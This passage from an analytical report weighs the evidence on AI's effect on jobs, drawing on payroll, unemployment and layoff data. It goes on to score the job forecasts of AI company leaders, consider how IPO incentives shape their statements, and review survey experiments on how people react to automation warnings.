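Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Young people have generally done badly in occupations that mostly employ graduates. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9 points. In a second sample of firms it shrinks to 6, which could be chance. Perhaps something else hurt recent graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Researchers cannot tell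 from payroll records which explanation is right.

Remote work may also matter, because managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much more.

The pattern also may not hold for the whole country. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and have more exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The results are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health and government, where the survey's figures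 may be less reliable because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration.

So the decline in young people's office jobs is probably real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the economy as a whole. Tucker's figures are consistent with this. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which weakens the case that AI caused the decline, since few employers could have put a chatbot to much use within months. Some may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, describes such anticipation as a central difficulty in measuring AI's effects.

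### Companies that adopt AI, in the US and abroad

Some researchers compare employers instead of occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes a résumé study that identified firms advertising for people to integrate generative AI into their operations. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms had fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms. The fall came from slower hiring, and the trend in senior employment didn't change.

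*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), the largest international study, found a milder effect. It analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, comparing the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. An affiliate that gets AI from its parent is less likely to have adopted it in response to its own staffing problems, so the comparison comes closer to isolating AI's effect.

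Juniors became a smaller share of the staff at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of senior staff grew. For example, if an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, its junior share falls from 40 to 36 percent even though it still has 40 juniors. Total employment seems to have grown modestly. Chandar worked on both this study and the payroll study, so the difference between their results is not a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

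In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Employers had reorganized tasks instead, and some people who adopted AI had moved into better-paid occupations. But that was late 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work. An average across all workers could also hide a drop in hiring among the youngest.

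Few studies have found a large effect on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, is an exception. It reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed US occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was by far the largest among service workers and absent among top earners, which is odd because AI is used most heavily in well-paid office work. The ADP records also show little difference in base pay, so I would not rely on this result yet.

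### Unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 study for Anthropic looked for higher unemployment instead of fewer jobs. They reasoned that a drop in job openings does little harm if people easily find work elsewhere, but an unemployed person by definition wants work and hasn't found it.

The measure, "observed exposure", counts a task if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude automates count in full, tasks where it assists count half, and the measure weights each task by the time it takes. Someone who spends 40 percent of the week on tasks that Claude automates and 20 percent on tasks where it assists would have an exposure of 50 percent. Computer programmers score 75 percent, the highest of any occupation. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

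Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who have no exposure, using the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to school.

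Later studies agree that unemployment has not risen. The newest, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), looks at the group with most reason to worry, using the household survey for June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu expected 2026 to be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

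Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure to AI was linked to changes in employment or unemployment. A year later the lab still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a job as an analyst and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't counted as unemployed either. The household survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so a modest rise in their unemployment is hard to detect.

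Rodgers and Kassens do attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* lists the other explanations they tested, including a general fall in demand for labor, shrinking manufacturing and a smaller foreign-born population. Demand for AI skills has grown alongside many other changes since 2022, so the estimate may include some of their effects.

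### Counting layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month.

The count may be too high because investors may prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that critics including Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, have suggested that Block's cuts in February were "AI washing" of this kind.

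Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI also swing too much to reflect what AI can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 for which employers cited AI, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month. In October it counted 1,265, a drop of 97 percent. A few large companies can dominate a month's total, and employers have since gone back to citing market and economic conditions more often.

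Some companies cut jobs because of AI even though AI doesn't take over the work. A company might dismiss 100 marketing staff to help pay for a data center, for example, and leave their work undone or pass it to colleagues. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026.

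However, the count leaves out jobs that disappear without an announcement. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees resign or retire in a year, the company can cut 100 jobs by not replacing them. Goldman's economists tried to estimate the whole effect with a model, which put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs, but over a year it adds up to less than 0.1 percent of the labor force.

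Goldman thinks AI's effect on hiring has been spreading. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's August research described the effect as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October a Goldman memo said it had become visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Younger workers may not be the only ones affected. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI layoffs hurt workers aged 35 and over the most, because they need about five weeks longer to find a job.

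AI is also creating some jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend. These jobs help keep national unemployment low, but they end when the buildings are finished, and few suit people laid off from work such as copywriting.

### How a large loss can hide

Suppose that 5 percent of the US labor force, or 8.5 million people, hold entry-level jobs that are exposed to AI. This is fairly generous, since workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Suppose also that 30 percent of these workers leave or move up each year, and that employers normally replace all of them. Finally, suppose that AI leads employers to permanently cut this replacement hiring by a fifth.

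Employers now fill 24 percent of the original jobs each year instead of 30 percent. The number of jobs falls by 6 percent in the first year, then more slowly because fewer workers are left to leave, until it settles 20 percent below where it began.

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in exposed entry-level jobs | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| Missing jobs | 510,000 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |
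| Rise in national unemployment if everyone shut out is unemployed | 0.3 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Rise if a quarter of them are unemployed | 0.08 points | 0.16 points | 0.25 points |

The last row is probably closer to the truth, since many people who miss out will take another job, stay in education or stop looking. After three years, more than a million entry-level jobs would be gone, and the unemployment rate would have risen from 4.0 to about 4.2 percent. The rate changed by more than that between March and November 2026.

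Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers is more sensitive than the national unemployment rate, but it could still miss a small effect. They estimate that it can detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the unexposed group's. The exposed group is a quarter of all workers, so one point is roughly 400,000 people.

They give two examples of job losses they would certainly see in the data. In the first, employers lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, which raises unemployment in the most exposed quarter from 3 to 43 percent and the national rate from 4 to 13 percent. This case is extreme but within the range of Amodei's warning. The second is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed quarter doubles from 3 to 6 percent, as the national rate doubled between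 2007 and 2009. This would add about 1.3 million unemployed people but raise the national rate by only three quarters of a percentage point.

The comparison works best for people who lose a job. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so it can't classify a graduate who has never worked. If AI mainly makes it harder for new entrants to get hired, much of the harm falls on people the method can't assign to either group. The comparison would also miss a rise in unemployment that hit all workers equally.

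### What would show up first

Job postings respond sooner than other measures, within days or weeks of a change in employers' plans, but they are unreliable. Revelio Labs found 40 percent fewer postings for the most exposed occupations than for the least exposed in July 2026, and 29 percent fewer in September. A gap that narrows that much in two months can't support a conclusion. AI also makes it easy to write job advertisements, so employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling. A gap that widened for six months or more would be worth taking seriously, especially if hiring also fell.

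New claims for unemployment benefits are published weekly and rise soon after mass layoffs. They don't capture slow hiring, because graduates looking for a first job usually can't claim. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) concluded from claims, job postings, weekly payroll growth and several other fast measures that the labor market had regained some momentum in September. The government later cut its estimates of September and October job growth by a combined 78,000 and then reported the fall in November, so even a careful reading of fast data can mislead for a month or two.

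Payroll records become available after about two months and show which age groups are affected. If AI has only made employers choosier about beginners, the employment shortfall in jobs exposed to AI should stay among the youngest workers. Exposed workers aged 26 to 30 already show a shortfall, though a smaller one. This may partly be the same people growing older, since those who were 25 when ChatGPT came out are now 29. A shortfall among workers in their late thirties would mean that AI had begun to affect people with experience. So would a rise in the rate at which exposed workers leave or lose their jobs, which has so far been falling.

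Household survey results come out within weeks, but researchers have to combine many months of them to distinguish a one-point difference between exposed and unexposed workers from chance. Government records that match employers with workers are much more complete but take much longer to come out. Tucker's May 2026 paper, for example, used data only up to the middle of 2025. The most trustworthy data on how AI agents affected hiring in late 2026 will probably not be available until late 2027.

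## How far can the forecasts, and the companies making them, be trusted?

Until better employment data arrive, people choosing a degree or drafting a law have to rely partly on forecasts, and many of the best-known ones come from people who sell AI. AI company leaders have a fair record of predicting what AI would be able to do, although the abilities have sometimes arrived later than they said. They have almost no record on jobs, because most of their job forecasts are either for dates that haven't arrived or too vague to check.

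### Earlier alarms about machines

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though people often remember him as a prophet of mass unemployment. He predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work 15 hours a week. Incomes have risen about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen far less.

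In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers argued that cybernation would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor, so society could no longer rely on jobs to distribute income. They wanted a guaranteed income for everyone. US unemployment fell from a little over 5 percent at the time to below 4 percent two years later.

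Congress had meanwhile set up a national commission on automation, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966. The commission concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs, but that overall unemployment depends mainly on whether total spending grows fast enough. It also recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and asked Congress to consider an income floor, so the two groups disagreed more about the causes of unemployment than about what to do about it.

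In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the most quoted modern estimate, which put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could take over 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do and said they were not trying to predict how many jobs employers would automate, but many people took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of jobs would disappear.

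Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used Frey and Osborne's judgments about technology but estimated 9 percent. They relied on survey data about individual workers' tasks, because two people with the same job title can do quite different work. For example, Frey and Osborne rated bookkeeping clerks as almost certain to be automatable, but most bookkeepers in the survey did some of their work in groups or face to face. US employers added about 20 million jobs in the decade after the 47 percent estimate, which refutes the popular version of that estimate but doesn't test the original claim.

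Massenkoff and McCrory, in their March 2026 study for Anthropic, cite a similar estimate that roughly a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. They add that the government's forecasts for each occupation have been only slightly more useful than extending past trends in a straight line.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. A student who avoided radiology because of his 2016 forecast would have passed up a secure and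 well-paid profession.

In each of these cases, the forecasters predicted employment from what they knew about machines, but employment also depends on demand, on how jobs combine tasks, and on how employers respond. Still, this record is weaker evidence against Amodei than it first appears. In 1966, the commission assumed that people could do the new jobs that extra spending created. Amodei's central claim is that AI will be able to do those jobs too, and the earlier cases don't test that claim.

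### Forecasts that have come due

Amodei made one of the most closely examined AI forecasts at a Council on Foreign Relations event on March 10, 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months.

The first deadline passed in September 2025. When The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, it gave an F. The following month Amodei told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said that it applied to many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that Claude wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's shared code.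 Looking only at Anthropic is a generous test, since Amodei had not limited his forecast to the company.

Redwood Research expected AI to take 9 to 15 months, rather than 3 to 6, to reach the point of writing 90 percent of code. In June 2026, about 15 months after the original forecast, Anthropic put the share at more than 80 percent, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30 percent in April 2025.

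The technology blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at the forecast a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he conceded that AI may well be writing 90 percent of all new lines of code. Nobody has counted, but this is possible even if many software developers barely use AI, because those who use agents produce so much more code. For example, if half of developers left all their coding to agents and produced eight times as many lines as the other half, who used no AI, then AI would write eight of every nine lines, or 89 percent.

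Amodei's prediction largely came true, but at least several months later than he had said. He had not predicted that programmers would lose their jobs at the same pace. At the same event, he said they would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions, and would become more productive until AI took over those tasks too. Anyone who took "90 percent of the code" to mean "90 percent of the programmers" would have been badly wrong, because the profession kept growing.

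Mark Zuckerberg's forecasts are harder to judge. In January 2025 he forecast an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer, but he gave no way to test whether it had arrived. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reported that in April 2025 he said AI would probably do about half the development of one project within a year. Only Meta has the records to check the second forecast.

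Other forecasts can be checked soon. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The headline of Angelo's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026) changed "most" tasks to "all white-collar work". Suleyman's phrase could mean either that AI will be able to do most of these tasks or that employers will have handed them over to it. The first forecast could be right or close to it, given how fast AI's scores on freelance projects have risen. The second is very likely to be wrong, because only about 20 percent of firms used AI in even one part of their business in mid-2026.

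Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in mid-2025 that a "drop in white-collar workers" within two to five years was almost guaranteed, even if AI progress stalled (Fortune, 2025). He did not say how large the drop would be, so even a small decline would make him right, and high interest rates could cause one as easily as AI could.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
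|---|---|---|---|
| *What AI can do* | | | |
| Zuckerberg: AI can work as a mid-level engineer | January 2025 | December 2025 | No agreed test |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Amodei: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% confident) | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not due |
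| Suleyman: AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Not due |
| *Jobs* | | | |
| Amodei: unemployment "could" reach 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not due; rate is 4.0% |
| Douglas: fewer white-collar workers | June 2025 | June 2027 to June 2030 | Not due |
| McCrory: AI causes no noticeable rise in unemployment | July 2026 | July 2027 | Not due |

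None of the job forecasts has reached its final deadline. The closest thing to a result is Sam Altman's admission in May 2026 that OpenAI had judged the technology more accurately than its economic effects, which matches the older record. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of US white-collar workers. Ford has since hired hundreds of engineers, partly to check the quality of its automated tools, according to Tencent Technology's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ford is only one company, so its hiring is weak evidence about the whole country.

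### The May 2025 sentence

The most famous job forecast, Amodei's, is a paraphrase by Axios. Axios quoted his other remarks directly, but wrote in its own words that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent "in the next one to five years".

Other journalists then made the prediction sound stronger. In *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, Morris (2025) presented the job cuts as the cause of the unemployment and gave only the upper figure of 20 percent. By January 2026, an article in Fortune (2026) was saying Amodei had predicted that these jobs "will be eliminated". In Axios's report of what he told them, Amodei had not said "will".

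The first difficulty is that US statisticians do not count entry-level jobs. The term could mean jobs held by people in their early twenties, jobs that require no experience, or the lowest grade in each firm. The definition greatly affects how much unemployment a forecast implies. Suppose 8.5 million people, 5 percent of the labor force, hold entry-level office jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by 2.5 points, from 4 to 6.5 percent.

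Raising US unemployment to 10 percent would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20 percent would mean about 27 million more. If all of them came from half of the entry-level office jobs, there would have to be between 20 and 55 million such jobs. The higher number is more than half of all US knowledge jobs, as Anthropic's economists define them. The warning's two predictions, about entry-level jobs and unemployment, are therefore consistent only if "entry-level" covers a great many people or if AI also destroys millions of other jobs. In the second case, the warning is much broader than its well-known phrase about entry-level jobs.

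"Wipe out" could mean that employers lay people off, stop hiring, or keep the jobs but change the tasks. "One to five years" might be when the losses begin or when they are complete, and it might apply only to the unemployment rate. A single month at 10 percent unemployment could fulfill the forecast, or Amodei might have meant a lasting rise. The forecast also doesn't account for a rise from a recession.

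Amodei could have made claims that anyone could check in 2030, for example:

1. The official US unemployment rate will be at least 10 percent for three months in a row before June 2030.
2. In May 2030, the firms in the ADP payroll sample will employ at least 50 percent fewer people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations than in May 2025.
3. Before June 2030, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers will rise by at least 10 percentage points more than among workers with no exposure.

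The first is easy to check but would count a rise from any cause. The second replaces "entry-level" with an age group, which is imperfect but measurable. It also shows how bold the original claim was. Employment in this group fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or roughly 3 percent a year, and halving it in five years would take a fall of 13 percent a year. The third is tied more closely to AI, because a recession that hit all workers equally would not satisfy it.

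Each claim still needs a probability, which only Amodei can supply. He was willing to give one at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he put his confidence that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

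(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

Suppose Amodei had given his first claim a 25 percent chance and a skeptic had given it 5 percent. If unemployment stayed low until June 2030, Amodei would score (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 and the skeptic 0.0025, where lower is better. This would be only weak evidence that the skeptic had the better estimate, because the outcome had a probability of 95 percent if the skeptic was right and 75 percent if Amodei was. A listener who trusted the two equally beforehand should afterwards put a 56 percent probability on the skeptic being right and 44 percent on Amodei.

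Many forecasts together are much more informative. Here are the average scores of people who made 20 separate forecasts and gave each one the same probability:

| Stated probability | Average score if none of the 20 events happens | Average score if 5 of the 20 happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If five of the 20 events happen, the person who gave each a 25 percent chance beats the skeptic who thought them less likely. If none happens, the 25 percent forecast is hard to defend, because it implies only a 0.3 percent chance of that result if the events are independent. AI leaders have made far fewer than 20 dated forecasts about jobs, so nobody can judge them this way yet.

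A statement that something "could" happen can't be scored, because it is compatible with both a 1 percent chance, which would score 0.0001 if nothing happened, and a 99 percent chance, which would score 0.98. Such a statement therefore can't count for or against Amodei as a forecaster.

A slightly more specific forecast can be scored. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as a best guess of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65 percent chance that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by six months. The miss therefore scores about 0.42, worse than a 50 percent forecast would have scored. But Redwood Research worried that criticism like this would discourage specific predictions, and said it would praise AI company leaders for making them. That worry is reasonable, since Amodei's forecast can be marked wrong only because it was specific.

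### What the warnings and reassurances cost

Employers may take a warning about job losses as a sign that the product can replace staff, and investors may take it as a sign that the market is huge, which is why critics call such warnings "doom marketing". Voters and legislators hear a reason to restrict the product. The MIT economist David Autor said technology leaders had realized that it is terrible marketing to announce that your great new product will wreck the economy, according to Tencent Technology. A warning can therefore help or hurt a company, depending on who hears it. Such warnings are more valuable as advertising to Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, than to a company that sells to the general public.

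Amodei's proposed "token tax" on AI revenue is modest evidence that he means what he says, because it would cost Anthropic money. But all his competitors would pay it too, so the companies could pass much of it on to customers, and endorsing a tax that doesn't exist costs him nothing. He also gives billionaires a selfish reason to support new taxes, saying that if they don't back a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", as Fortune reported in January 2026.

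His warnings may also hurt Anthropic in court. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

Reassurance might be worth more to AI companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $59 billion at the midpoint. If gloomy talk lowered the price by 1 percent, Anthropic would raise nearly $600 million less. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy adviser quoted by Tencent Technology, argued that no company can win over bankers and small investors while talking about social collapse and mass unemployment.

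The dates only partly fit the theory that Amodei softened his views to please investors. He gave his most hopeful account of automation on May 5, 2026, at Anthropic's own event for financial firms. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed its draft prospectus. If he was trying to please investors, he should have stayed hopeful until the shares were on sale. But he returned to warning of lasting job losses that same month, and in November he disclosed a training delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to *The making of Anthropic*.

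Amodei risks less than most chief executives when he says things investors dislike. He and his six co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so shareholders would find it hard to silence him, although a separate trust appoints the majority of the board.

The prospectus is a poor test of Anthropic's honesty about jobs. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so lawyers have every reason to list them all. Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic played down the danger from AI in order to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti complains that the filing treats job displacement as a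 financial risk to Anthropic and doesn't describe how it might harm workers. He proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. This would suit its legal status as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people it affects as well as its shareholders' profits.

Legal liability seems to make the company's language more careful. Amodei told Benioff that the 90 percent forecast was "absolutely true", but the prospectus passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) refers only to "a large and growing share of our code".

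Altman's reassurance in May 2026 required him to admit he had been wrong, but it also suited OpenAI's plans. Suleyman's forecast helps to sell Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, and he will face no consequences if it is wrong until 2027 at the earliest. These motives are a reason to check both claims against other evidence. Altman's claim is consistent with the employment figures so far, while Suleyman's has yet to be tested.

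### Whether staff can contradict the company

Outsiders can trust a company's research more if its staff are allowed to publish findings the company dislikes. Anthropic has let its economists contradict the chief executive's tone, and sometimes his claims, as McCrory did in his July 2026 essay. In an article about the essay that month, Lichtenberg called this "publicly straddling two positions".

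However, that essay and the September scenarios were both milder than Amodei's warnings, and both came out while the company was preparing to sell shares. They show that staff can publish results that contradict him, but a harder test would be whether staff could publish a result that damaged sales, such as evidence that Anthropic's customers were laying people off. On human extinction, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic research leader, has made public statements that may go further than the prospectus, according to The State of AI, a little-known news site. That is riskier for the company, since investors could compare his statements with the prospectus.

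OpenAI has a more troubled record. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, and that one of its economists had resigned after telling colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of that research.

In the Pew survey that compared the public with AI experts, 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that 31 percent of adults trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21 percent in 2023. These questions are about conduct, and a person could distrust Anthropic's conduct but believe its forecasts, or the reverse.

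Redwood Research trusts specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, because Anthropic has more ways of catching errors in them. It gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks in interviews. Only one of the three job forecasts in the table, McCrory's, first appeared in its author's own writing.

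## What warnings do to the people who hear them

Even a reliable forecast of job losses helps people only if they respond sensibly. In survey experiments, telling people about automation makes them slightly more worried and sometimes more in favor of retraining or government help. These experiments measured almost entirely what people said they would do. Employers may react more strongly, since managers who watched a two-minute video about AI displacing workers planned to hire fewer people.

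### The experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a message and then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference between the groups' answers, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the message.

Some researchers tested messages about the whole economy. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults for an article in *The Journal of Politics*, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarizes. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read a statement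 in which a fictional politician said AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested the effect of reassurance rather than warnings. In early 2019 they told some of their 5,147 US and German respondents that new technology need not reduce employment, citing a study of many countries that found no net job losses from robots.

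Other studies gave workers information about their own occupation. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told some of 3,012 employed people in Germany what share of their occupation's core tasks computers or machines could do. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 US workers and showed about half of them a probability of losing their job to automation within ten years. The probability was the average guess of people in the same occupation in an earlier survey, but Golin and Rauh told some participants that it came from expert economists at Oxford.

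| Experiment | Worry | Own training | Policy views | Change of career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang: a date for job-threatening AI | Up for the three dates combined; generally no higher for nearer dates | — | No change | — |
| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement | No change about own job | — | 6.7 points more people want politicians to act; gone about two months later | — |
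| Arntz and colleagues: reassurance | Down 0.15 standard deviations about national unemployment; no significant change about own job | No change on average | No change on average | No change on average |
| Lergetporer and colleagues: share of tasks machines can do | Up 0.10 standard deviations about own future at work | Up 4.6 points in highly automatable jobs | — | Likelihood of training for a new career up 5.2 points in highly automatable jobs |
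| Golin and Rauh: probability of losing the job | — | No significant change | More support for taxes and basic income | No significant change |

A dash means the outcome is not among the main findings. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations is small. It leaves the typical person who read the reassurance less worried than 56 percent of those who didn't, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

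All five experiments took place before Amodei's May 2025 warning and before AI agents could finish a day's programming work on their own. The same messages might have larger effects now.

### Worry and retraining

Warnings may add little worry because most people already expect job losses. In the three-country survey, 66 percent of those who read no statement thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Reassurance is a less familiar message, and Arntz and colleagues found that it calmed people who had been neutral or pessimistic about technology.

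It did not significantly calm their fears about their own jobs. Arntz and colleagues found that concern about national unemployment and concern about one's own job were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. This may be why the pessimistic statement changed people's views on policy but not their fears about their own jobs.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the distant date of 2060 was the only one that significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. With only about 600 people in each group, the difference between the dates could also be due to chance. Still, the result counts against the idea that an earlier date frightens people into paying attention.

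Using AI may affect fear more than reading about it does. Hartley and colleagues found that among US workers in similar occupations, each extra ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job to AI. Anthropic's follow-up survey of Claude users suggested the opposite, so the link is unsettled.

The two experiments that told people about their own occupation got different results on retraining. In Germany, workers in highly automatable jobs put their chance of taking further training at 37.6 percent if they received no information, and 4.6 points higher if they did. The information almost closed the gap between them and workers in safer occupations. In the US, even people who learned that their job was at more risk than they had thought were no more inclined to retrain.

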